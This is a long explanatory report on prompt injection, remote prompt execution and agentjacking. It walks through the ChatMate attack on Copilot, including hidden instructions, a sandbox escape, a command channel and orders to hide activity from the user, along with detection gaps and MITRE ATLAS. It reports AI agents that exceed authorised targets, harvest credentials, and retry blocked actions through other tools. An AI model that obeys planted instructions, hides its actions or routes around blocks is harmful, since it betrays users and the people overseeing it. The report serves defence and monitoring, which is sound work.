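# How security teams and vendors can monitor new classes of attack on AI systems, such as remote prompt execution

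## What do prompt injection and remote prompt execution mean?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker plants text in something the model reads, and the model follows that text as though the user or developer had written it. Remote prompt execution (RPE) goes further by letting an outsider repeatedly send prompts to somebody else's signed-in AI assistant and read the responses. The term comes from *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (July 2026), in which Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the data-security company Rubrik, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

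An AI assistant is a product in which a language model answers a user and can read that user's files, mail or other data. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, often several in a row without the user approving each one. Many current products are both.

People use the phrase "AI attack" for three different things. The first is an attack on an AI system, such as prompt injection. The second is an attack by people who use AI to do ordinary hacking better. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its GPT-6.2 Astra model on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. The model achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target machine, in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The third is an intrusion that an AI agent carries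 out on its own. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes how an autonomous agent exploited two flaws in the data-processing pipeline of Hugging Face, a large public repository of AI models and datasets, and harvested internal credentials. Hugging Face confirmed the case in July 2026. OpenAI later built a test with that incident in mind, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

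The categories overlap in practice. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes using Copilot to help find a weakness in Copilot itself. What follows is mainly about attacks on AI systems.

### How an assistant builds its input

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it by predicting the next one. Anything an assistant should take into account in its answer has to be in that sequence. In Microsoft's description of Copilot, the user first types a request in an app such as Word. Copilot then searches the emails, chats and documents that this user can open for relevant material, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It adds what it finds to the request, along with text from any attached file, and sends everything to the model.

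The model can get more input by making a tool call, a request to run a function such as searching mail or fetching a web page. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there. One common tool runs code. Language models are poor at mechanical computation, as Rubrik Zero Labs explains, so vendors let the model write a short program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code away from other systems.

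Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI model to summarise a supplier's report. Someone has added a sentence to the report, in white text on a white background, asking that any summary end with the word "marigold". The manager cannot see it, but software that extracts text from a file often drops the colour, so the sentence can reach the model as ordinary text. The model receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the report in one sequence, so it may well treat the hidden sentence as another request and end the summary with "marigold".

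This is a harmless case of indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker never needs access to the assistant. In a direct injection, the person typing tries to override the developer's rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined "prompt injection", reserves the term "jailbreaking" for attempts to talk a model into embarrassing output. He complains that people who confuse the two terms dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, when it puts their own data at risk.

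The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, ran something close to the marigold experiment on a large scale to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hid an instruction in each submitted PDF to include in any review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The phrases turned up in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and a person checked each of those reviews. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

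If, instead of a flower, the hidden sentence asks for a search of the manager's mailbox, the same mechanism can lead to a tool call with real consequences.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is often compared to SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which define the command in advance so that the database engine never runs the user's text as part of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because inside the model there are no separate channels for commands and data, "only ever 'next token'".

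Vendors use special markers to show the model where the user's words and tool results begin, and train it to give the user's words more authority than tool results. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why the labels fail. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then put text written in a user's style under the label for tool output. In one model, the probes registered 88% user and 9% tool, which suggests that the style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data,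 the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion between roles to 70% where they measured the most.

Those attack experiments used models from 2025, and newer models resist such attacks much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from a benchmark of indirect injections. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the same kind of test.

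Models followed ICML's hidden instruction 80% of the time but a benchmark's hidden instructions only 0.2% of the time. The gap is probably due partly to differences between the models, but the requests also differ. Benchmark attacks aim at some harm, which vendors train their models to refuse, while a request to use a certain phrase looks innocent. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) treats following innocent-looking instructions as a failure in its own right, in which leftover to-do notes and formatting hints can steer a model with no attacker involved.

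Low success rates can also mislead. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences lean on memorised attack patterns. If so, a good score is weaker evidence of protection against an attack nobody has tried yet. An attacker can also send the same document to many people, and at 0.2% per attempt, a thousand recipients would give about two successes. That estimate is rough because such percentages measure attempts in a test environment, not the odds of a breach in production, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out for OpenAI's own figures.

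*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from the success of the attack. Every ICML submission contained a hidden instruction, but it had no effect unless a reviewer gave the file to a model and the model complied. A detector that looks only for the presence of an instruction would have flagged every submission, whether or not the attack succeeded.

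*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that even if an agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, hostile data could still corrupt what it passes to its tools. For example, an agent that ignores every instruction it finds in outside data may still pay an invoice to the false account number printed on it.

### The lethal trifecta

An injected instruction does little damage in an assistant that can reach nothing of value. Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination that makes an assistant exploitable:

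- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off.

With all three in place, a stranger can use an email to tell the assistant what to fetch and where to send it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes much the same thing using the older terms "source" and "sink". The attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

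Copilot has two of the three by default, as Embrace The Red observes, because it reads the user's mail and documents, some of which strangers write. Outside communication is the only part that anyone can realistically restrict. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from ChatGPT to Slack, and says that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. These fixes did not stop the models from following planted text.

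Removing any one of the three would stop this kind of theft, but each is also a reason to buy the product. Ori Lahav, one of the Rubrik researchers, said at a press briefing in Tokyo in November that the same elements that make AI useful create the risk, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* (2026).

### Remote prompt execution

Rubrik Zero Labs defines RPE as a "post-compromise capability". The attacker can repeatedly send prompts to a victim's authenticated assistant, receive the output and adapt the next prompt, without any further action from the victim. "Post-compromise" means that the term covers what the attacker can do after gaining access, however they gained it. ChatMate began with an indirect prompt injection in a Word document, but another case of RPE could begin differently.

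An attacker can steal data with a single outgoing message, but RPE needs traffic in both directions so that the compromised system can receive orders and return results. Defenders call this kind of connection a command-and-control channel, and intruders have long maintained them with computers they have broken into. In RPE, the orders are prompts in ordinary language.

The name "remote prompt execution" (RPE) deliberately echoes remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code on a victim's machine from a distance. Rubrik (2026) makes the comparison in an event announcement, which describes an attacker who can "run" arbitrary prompts in the user's chat session. Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* had already used a similar pun, "remote copilot execution". Whether RPE is new is a separate question. The table compares RPE with RCE and with an indirect injection that triggers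 only once.

| | Remote code execution | Single indirect injection | Remote prompt execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The code that a machine runs | An instruction written in advance | A series of prompts, each written after reading the last answer |
| Whose permissions apply | Those of the program or account under attack | Those of the signed-in user | Those of the signed-in user |
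| How long it lasts | Until the program stops or defenders remove the attacker's foothold | Usually one answer or task | As long as the session and the attacker's channel stay open |

Long-term memory complicates the last row. Embrace The Red shows that a planted document could write instructions into Copilot's memory, where they affected every later conversation until someone cleared them. Microsoft reported a fix in December 2025.

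RPE is less reliable than RCE because a model may refuse or misread a prompt, whereas a computer runs the code it receives. But RPE requires far less knowledge of the victim's systems. In the Tokyo demonstration that HeadTopics describes, the attacker asked Copilot for every document containing passwords, and Copilot answered.

Microsoft limits Copilot to data that the signed-in user may open. This keeps employees out of colleagues' files, but it doesn't stop an outsider who is using an employee's assistant. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what the models can do, since nobody can guarantee that they won't be fooled.

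### How defenders usually find intruders

Antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are patterns from known malicious files. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches processes and files on each computer for signs of attack, such as a word processor starting a command shell. Network monitoring looks for traffic to servers that earlier attackers used. The address of such a server is an indicator of compromise, a trace of a known attack. Identity logs record who signed in, when and from where, and can reveal a stolen password if one account signs in from two distant countries within an hour. Alerts from all these systems go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that decides which to investigate.

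These methods work best when an attack involves something unusual, such as a strange file, an unexpected process, a bad address or an improbable login. In RPE, the attacker sends prompts to a genuine assistant through the victim's own account, and Fiehler describes ChatMate as an attack with no malware alerts.

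## Why did the ChatMate attack leave the victim so little to see?

Almost everything in the ChatMate attack happened on Microsoft's computers. The victim's machine uploaded a Word document and displayed an answer, which are both routine actions, so its security software had very little to detect. Whether anyone could have noticed a given step depends on where it took place and who keeps records there.

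### The attack step by step

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Ori Lahav explained the attack through an imaginary employee called John. An attendee's notes on the talk, *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, retell the story. Late on a Friday, a company with which John is about to sign a contract emails him a long form. He would rather not fill it in, so he hands it to Copilot. The sender is an attacker, and the form sets off this sequence:

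1. Copilot reads instructions that the attacker has hidden in the form.
2. It follows them and runs the attacker's code in its sandbox.
3. The code exploits a flaw to gain full control of the sandbox.
4. It exploits further flaws to break out onto the host, which is the machine underneath the sandbox.
5. The host has internet access, which the sandbox lacks, so the code opens a connection from there to the attacker.
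6. The attacker types a prompt, Copilot answers it using John's access, and the answer travels back to the attacker, who types the next one.

In the talk's example, the attacker asks what is on John's calendar, learns of a meeting about acquiring a company, and then asks about that company. The attacker can keep asking until Copilot reaches its turn limit. John sees only the result of the task he asked for. Rubrik Zero Labs explains that the attacker's prompts enter Copilot as output from the program in the sandbox. The hidden instructions tell Copilot to obey that output and not to tell the user that it is running code.

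Lahav nearly stopped at step 5. For about a week he thought an attacker could get only what Copilot placed in the sandbox, such as the uploaded form. Then he realised that the connection could also carry prompts inward, giving the attacker access to the emails, calendar events and files that *ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) lists as exposed. This wider access does more damage, but it also affects detection, because an attacker who searches John's mailbox through Copilot may leave entries in records that his employer can read. Theft from the sandbox alone would never touch the mailbox.

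Copilot could not edit files, according to the notes on the talk, so Lahav ruled out ransomware as a goal of the attack. He also checked whether he could reach other customers' data from the host, but no other customer shared the machine. Microsoft had fixed the flaws before Rubrik recorded its demonstration, so the recording simulates the connection to the attacker. Rubrik Zero Labs says the rest is real and that Lahav had earlier sent uploaded documents out over the host's connection. He developed the attack from his own Copilot account, without targeting an unsuspecting company.

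### The fix and the confusion over its date

Lahav found five flaws across four Microsoft products. He reported the sandbox flaw and the escape to Microsoft on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 19 March and the escape in mid-April, and paid a bounty of $48,000. The escape is listed as CVE-2026-32193 (a CVE number is a public identifier for one specific software vulnerability) and has a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Rubrik published its account on 30 July, more than three months after the second fix.

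Some press reports give a later date for the patch. Callahan (2026), for instance, puts it in June. That date probably comes from the Microsoft Security Response Center's advisory, *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), which was published on 9 June and lists the security update under the same day. HeadTopics and Rubrik both report that Microsoft finished repairing its own servers in April.

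The two dates are consistent if Microsoft repaired the machines behind Copilot first and announced the flaw to everyone else in June. Customers use AKS to run their own software on groups of machines in Microsoft's cloud. In the advisory, Microsoft asks those customers to install an update, whereas HeadTopics reports that companies using Copilot did not need to do anything.

The advisory does not mention Copilot. Microsoft filed the flaw under AKS and described an attacker who runs an untrusted container there (a container is a package that isolates a program from the rest of the machine). A security team that searched new advisories for the name of its AI assistant would have missed this one. Even a team that read it would have had no reason to review its Copilot records from the winter, when the flaw was still open.

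Nobody has reported criminals using ChatMate. Microsoft's advisory lists no exploitation and rates future exploitation as unlikely. The official CVE entry, MITRE's *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), includes a 10 June assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also lists no exploitation. Microsoft is well placed to judge, since it runs the hosts. But both entries cover only the AKS flaw, not whether anyone has controlled a victim's assistant by some other route.

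### Who could have seen what

Rubrik did not run the attack against a company with normal monitoring and report which alerts it failed to trigger. Any account of the traces therefore has to combine Microsoft's documentation of its records with inference from the attack's steps.

The customer's main record is the Copilot audit log. According to Microsoft, each entry identifies the user, the time and the app, and refers to the files, emails and other items that Copilot opened to produce its answer. Separate flags show whether Copilot detected an injection in something it opened and whether a user's prompt looked like a jailbreak attempt. None of the common fields Microsoft lists covers processes inside the code sandbox or network traffic from the host.

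In the table, "customer" means John's employer.

| Step | Likely trace | Who would hold it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| John receives the form and uploads it | The email, the file, and an audit entry that refers to the file, with a flag if Copilot detected the injection | Customer | Microsoft documents these fields; whether Copilot would have set the flag is unknown |
| Copilot runs the attacker's code | The code and its output | Microsoft, and perhaps John if he opened the code in the chat | Inference |
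| The code takes over the sandbox | Changes to the sandbox's own files and processes | Microsoft while the sandbox exists; afterwards nobody, unless Microsoft keeps a copy elsewhere | Inference |
| The code escapes to the host | Unusual requests to an internal service and new files on the host | Microsoft | Inference |
| The host connects to the attacker | An outgoing connection to an unfamiliar address | Microsoft | Inference |
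| The attacker's prompts reach Copilot | Text inside the output of a program | Microsoft if it keeps that output; otherwise nobody | Inference |
| Copilot searches John's mail, files and calendar | Audit entries that list the items under John's name | Customer | Microsoft documents the fields; that these searches would fill them is inference |
| Copilot answers John | A harmless reply to the request he made | Customer | HeadTopics and the notes on the talk both describe it |

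The attacker's prompts are the evidence an investigator would most want, and they may be the hardest to find. They all came in as program output, so a search of the user's prompts would miss them. John typed only one request, so the audit log might show a single request with a single reply.

The audit log would not contain the text of the prompt or the response. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* quotes Microsoft's guidance for investigators that audit logs "do not store full prompt and response text". Microsoft refers investigators to separate tools for that content, and says an administrator with the right permissions and policies in place can view prompt and response data in one of them. Text that reached Copilot from a program in a sandbox is arguably neither a prompt nor a response, so even a customer with the correct setup might not find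 it.

The customer's best lead is therefore the list of items Copilot opened. John asked for help with a form, and Copilot opened notes about an acquisition. An analyst who saw both might well ask why. But someone would have to check the list and know enough about John's work to see that the form didn't call for those notes. Even on an ordinary day, the list might contain plenty of items that a stranger couldn't explain.

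John may have had a small chance of noticing the attack. According to the notes on the talk, Copilot normally indicates that it is writing and running code, and the user can click to read it. But HeadTopics reported that in Rubrik's own demonstration, the victim's screen gave no clue to what was happening in the background. Even if the code had been one click away, few people filling in a form would open it, and fewer would understand it.

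Intruders often reveal themselves through trial and error inside a company's network before they do any harm. ChatMate's victim would probably not have seen this trial and error. Lahav discovered that Copilot's sandbox was built on an Azure product that anyone can rent, so he did much of the easily detected work in his own account, including sending a huge number of test requests to the internal service he later used to escape the sandbox. A criminal could do the same and run only the finished attack against the victim. Only Microsoft could have noticed the failed attempts, because they would all have happened on its infrastructure.

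### Where the detection gap comes from

A detection gap is a harmful action that an organisation's records or alerts would not show. The gap in ChatMate had several causes, and the sandbox flaws account for only some of them.

The harmful part of the form on John's laptop was text for Copilot to read, which was unlikely to match any antivirus signature. A scanner could have looked for text hidden from the reader, which is odd in a business document, and the form remained afterwards as evidence. But the program that did the damage never ran on the laptop. EDR software there would have recorded somebody opening a document and using Copilot.

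The attacker also never signed in, so identity logs would show only John's login. The attacker's searches stayed within John's permissions, and the audit log would list them under his name, at a time when he was at work and using Copilot.

Network monitoring would not have helped John's employer either. The traffic that crossed its network ran between John and Microsoft, as it did every day. A host in Microsoft's cloud made the connection to the attacker. That connection would probably have been the clearest sign of the attack, but John's employer had no way to see it.

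The attacker's orders were also hard to detect because they were in everyday language. Intruders who control a computer usually send it commands, and defenders can write rules to flag suspicious ones. But a request for a summary of today's meetings is something John might type himself, and an attacker can word it in many ways, so there is no fixed pattern to match.

Finally, security teams learn of many attacks because an employee notices something strange and reports it. John was the person most likely to do that here, but he got a harmless answer and his form was filled in, so he had no reason to complain.

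Microsoft's repairs in the spring closed this way out of the sandbox, but Copilot still acts with the user's permissions in Microsoft's cloud and follows instructions in plain language. Another attack could exploit these conditions without escaping the sandbox, as Varonis's earlier Reprompt attack did through Copilot's intended internet functions.

Rubrik's Fiehler calls the attack "nearly impossible to detect". Rubrik sells security products and unveiled tools for governing AI agents at the same conference, as SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) reports in an interview segment that Rubrik sponsored. The claim still seems close to the truth for John's employer, at least while the attack was going on. It is much more doubtful for Microsoft, because several steps involved activity on Microsoft's own machines that a sandbox has no ordinary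 reason to produce. Nobody has published a test of either case. In the notes on the talk, Lahav advised extensive monitoring of any session that has touched untrusted input, which would be odd advice if he thought monitoring could find nothing.

### Agentjacking: when the code runs on the customer's machine

In June 2026, Tenet Security, a company that specialises in protecting AI agents, described an attack it named "agentjacking", which runs on the customer's own computers. Its report, *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), calls the attack "invisible to every security control". If the location of the code matters as much as ChatMate suggests, agentjacking should be easier to see than the ChatMate attack.

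The attack starts at Sentry, a service that collects error reports from apps and websites. Developers put a public key in a website's code so that the site can send reports. The key only allows sending, and Sentry describes it as safe to publish, but anyone who copies it can submit a false report. Tenet wrote false reports with a recommended fix made to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent fetches the false report and may carry out the "fix" on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions.

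This is also indirect prompt injection, but it uses an error report instead of John's form. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives a success rate of 85% across the most popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet also found at least 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that would let a stranger send a false report. But an attack also needs a developer there who has connected a coding agent to Sentry and asks it to fix errors, and the count does not show how many organisations have one. Firmer evidence comes from what the company calls controlled testing, in which more than 100 agents acted on Tenet's reports, some of them at real organisations.

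Agentjacking also has no complete fix. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix it at the root, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one string of text. Sentry has a point, because any service that passes outsiders' text to an agent, such as through support tickets or public bug reports, has the same problem.

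Two of the causes behind ChatMate clearly apply here. The agent has the developer's permission to run commands, and the attacker's instructions are text that looks like helpful advice. Tenet emphasizes the permission, captioning a diagram of the attack "Every step is authorized, which is why no security control sees it." Infosecurity Magazine likewise reports that the attack gets past EDR because there is nothing malicious to detect.

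EDR software evaluates programs by what they do, even when they run under a legitimate account. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) describes Tenet's test, in which the agent downloaded a package from a public registry and ran it on the customer's computer. EDR software is designed to record both the download and the new process.

Two security companies have published records of what coding agents look like from that position. Neither tested agentjacking, and both sell endpoint protection, so they have an interest in showing that it works. Their data are still directly relevant to whether EDR can observe the commands an agent runs.

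Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of data from Windows computers in June 2026. Sophos' software recorded and blocked actions by coding agents. Among the rules that blocked something, those about access to stored credentials made up 56.2% of the hits, counted by number of machines, and those about running suspicious programs or commands made up another 28.8%. In one case, Codex tried to download a Python installer. The software blocked the method it used, so Codex tried several variations and then a different tool, which the software also blocked.

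The installer came from Python's official site. Sophos presents most of its examples as probably harmless work, and here Tenet's claim has some force. Human intruders try one tool after another when they hit an obstacle, and coding agents now routinely do the same. A team that receives such alerts every day from its own developers may start to ignore them. Or it may loosen the rules, which could also let a hijacked agent through.

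Elastic (2026) examined one case in more depth. On a Mac in July 2026, commands run under Claude Code logged in to an app through a temporary public address and retrieved figures from the app. They also made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet and installed components to maintain that connection after a restart. Elastic's software recorded the sequence and raised several alerts, including one from a rule written for AI tools that install something lasting. In a separate case, endpoint controls blocked a Cursor agent that tried to extract passwords from a Mac's keychain. Elastic also publishes a rule that gives its highest urgency to endpoint alerts from programs started by Claude, Cursor, Codex and similar tools.

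So "nothing to detect" is wrong as a general statement about EDR and coding agents. It is harder to say whether a typical EDR product would raise an alert for agentjacking. Developers install packages from public registries all day, so the download alone might not trigger one. The attacker would next collect secrets, and the chance of an alert depends heavily on which ones. The credential alerts that Sophos describes mostly concern passwords in browsers and in Windows. Tenet lists access keys held in environment variables, which are settings that programs on a developer's machine read all the time, so their theft could be much harder to notice.

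Tenet's tests don't settle the question either. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that traditional security tools missed the attack and that nothing set off an alarm. But Tenet made the package in its proof of concept for validation, and security software probably has less to detect in such a package than in one that steals passwords and installs a back door. The same article covers Tenet's launch as a company, eight days after Tenet published the research. Tenet's post concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is in the agent while it runs. Tenet has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it is in that business, though it may be right that agents need monitoring there.

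The two attacks are hard for defenders to see for different reasons. John's employer lacked most of the records because Microsoft held them. A company whose coding agent acts on a false error report probably has a record of the command on its own machine, but has to work out whether a developer wanted it. Elastic's analysts had several alerts and days of detailed records from one Mac, but still could not tell whether they were seeing an attack or a developer managing a dashboard remotely.

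## Where do reports of new AI attack classes first appear?

Researchers who find a new attack on an AI product usually report it privately to the vendor first. Microsoft had Lahav's report on Copilot's sandbox in February 2026, but Rubrik did not publish its full account until the end of July. In EchoLeak, an earlier attack, an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot hand over internal data without the user clicking on anything. The Aim Security researchers who found it had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Aim told Microsoft in January 2025 and published the details in June, after Microsoft had dealt with the flaw.

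Researchers wait to publish a flaw so that criminals can't use it before the vendor fixes it, and most customers would probably want researchers to wait. But the delay means that a security team starts looking for an attack months after it became possible, when some of the relevant records may have expired.

### How ChatMate became public

In the textbook order, a researcher first describes the attack in a post or talk. The vendor's advisory, a CVE number, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques and a detection rule follow, and perhaps later a report of criminals using the attack. The reports on ChatMate appeared in a different order.

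| Date in 2026 | What appeared | What a defender could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | A catalogue entry on a similar attack against another product, OpenClaw | Roughly how such an attack works |
| 5 June | The CVE number in a public tracker, with a post announcing a conference talk | The name "remote prompt execution" and a link to AI assistants |
| 9 June | Microsoft's advisory | A severe flaw in Azure Kubernetes Service and an update for it, with no mention of Copilot |
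| 30 July | Rubrik's account | How the whole attack fits together |
| August | The talk at Black Hat | More detail, and the researcher's advice to defenders |

The 5 June entry is Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026), a page in the security company's vulnerability tracker. It has no severity rating, and its only description is a social-media post about a talk accepted at Black Hat. The talk's title contains "Remote Prompt Execution", so the name was public almost eight weeks before Rubrik defined it. The post also gives the CVE number. An analyst who saw the post would have known, four days before Microsoft's advisory, that the flaw concerned AI assistants.

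A CVE number lets a team check whether it has installed the update for a flaw, but it doesn't describe an attack class. Some flaws in AI products never receive a CVE number.

A researcher's post explains far more, but its author chooses the attack's name, decides what counts as a new class and often sells protection against it. For example, Rubrik Zero Labs calls ChatMate the first publicly documented case of RPE, though the February catalogue entry gives some reason to doubt that.

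### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. MITRE, the American non-profit that also runs the CVE list, maintains it and models it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes how it is organised. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as getting in or taking data out. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a variant. Prompt injection is a technique, with direct, indirect and triggered injection as sub-techniques. Mitigations are defences against particular techniques. Each case study goes through one attack and names the technique used at each step.

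MITRE does not wait for criminals to use a technique before adding it to ATLAS. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* describes the contents as observed attacks together with realistic demonstrations by red teams, the people who attack a system in order to test it. Since September 2025, each technique has had a maturity level, which depends on the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

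- **Feasible:** someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red-team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it is effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor, such as a criminal group, has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

By these definitions ChatMate would count as demonstrated, since Lahav ran it against the real Copilot and nobody has reported criminals doing the same.

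Users can now filter ATLAS by maturity, but looking only at realized techniques would be a mistake for attacks like ChatMate. A technique becomes realized only after somebody notices an incident and reports it. If victims see little sign of an attack, the technique could stay at "demonstrated" for years while criminals use it.

ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. In August 2026, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) listed 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the total rose by about half in eleven months.

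Much of the new material in ATLAS came through Secure AI, a MITRE project whose sixteen contributors include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations by its April update. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, helped MITRE add the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques in autumn 2025. Zenity benefits commercially from having agent attacks in the catalogue, but it is also one of the companies that know most about them.

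MITRE publishes the data in machine-readable formats, so a team can use a short script to list what has changed since the previous month instead of reading each release in full.

### The OpenClaw investigation

Secure AI also helped to produce MITRE's first rapid-response report, which shows how quickly a catalogue can change once the facts are public. Its subject is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's own systems without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) published the report on 9 February and covered four cases from the previous 15 days:

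- On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher obtained credentials for connected applications and, by prompting an agent through its chat interface, got full control of the container it ran in.
- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated a poisoned "skill", which is a downloadable extension. A prompt hidden inside it could run code on the user's system.
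- On 1 February, a researcher reported that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the machine.
- On 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated that a malicious web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent. An attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server.

All four came from researchers, not criminals. MITRE gives a CVE number only for the malicious link, so a team that followed only CVE lists could easily have missed the other three.

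MITRE labels most techniques in the report "demonstrated". It uses "realized" for compromised third-party AI components and for data theft through an agent's tools. It describes seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but also says that all the techniques have been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless "unique" only means that MITRE wrote the entries during this investigation.

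The report also lacks mitigations for three techniques, for which MITRE writes "Still Under Investigation". A report that took longer to publish might have included them. One of the three techniques is escaping to the host, the step that connected ChatMate to the attacker.

*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) lists the techniques that recur across its cases, which may be its most useful part for a monitoring team. These techniques, which Sundar calls chokepoints, include prompt injection, calls to the agent's tools and changes to the agent's configuration. An alert on unexpected configuration changes could catch several different attacks, including some that nobody has named yet.

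*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, reports that MITRE created its case study of HiddenLayer's attack on 6 February, three days after the demonstration. By comparison, almost six months passed between Lahav's report to Microsoft and Rubrik's post. The comparison favours ATLAS because MITRE was working from published research. MITRE could not have catalogued ChatMate while only Microsoft and Rubrik knew about it.

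### Does ATLAS contain remote prompt execution?

The closest match is HiddenLayer's case, which ATLAS lists as AML.CS0051, "OpenClaw command & control via prompt injection". As in ChatMate, instructions hidden in outside content give an attacker a channel to someone else's AI. MITRE says in its summary that the attacker can keep sending commands. It doesn't say there that the attacker reads each answer before writing the next command, which is part of Rubrik's definition of remote prompt execution (RPE).

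The open control panels are a better match in that respect, because an outsider typed prompts into other people's agents and presumably read the replies. Rubrik's definition allows any means of access, so this case, which came six months before ChatMate, arguably counts as RPE. But Rubrik also describes RPE as control that follows "a single initial trigger", such as opening a document, and the control panels needed no trigger. Whether ChatMate came first therefore depends on which part of Rubrik's description one takes as essential.

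ATLAS also has a tactic called Command and Control. According to Akto, a security vendor, MITRE added it in the same release cycle as AI Service API, a technique added in response to a real incident called SesameOp. The SesameOp attackers used a legitimate AI service as a hidden channel to send commands and receive responses, whereas an RPE attacker gives the commands to the AI assistant itself. In both cases the traffic looks like ordinary use of AI.

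The latest ATLAS release that Damianakis and Psounis cite is v2026.08, from August. On a monthly schedule, several more should have followed. An analyst can check whether MITRE has since added remote prompt execution by searching the current data for the mechanism as well as the name.

The name RPE may never appear, because many classifications have no natural place for it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey, sorts attacks on AI agents into eight classes by the mechanism that decides the outcome. An attacker could gain RPE through several of these classes. ChatMate could go under prompt injection or under attacks on agents that run code, depending on which step the analyst considers decisive. Damianakis and Psounis examined 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and write that the best-known lists share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

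### What ATT&CK leaves out

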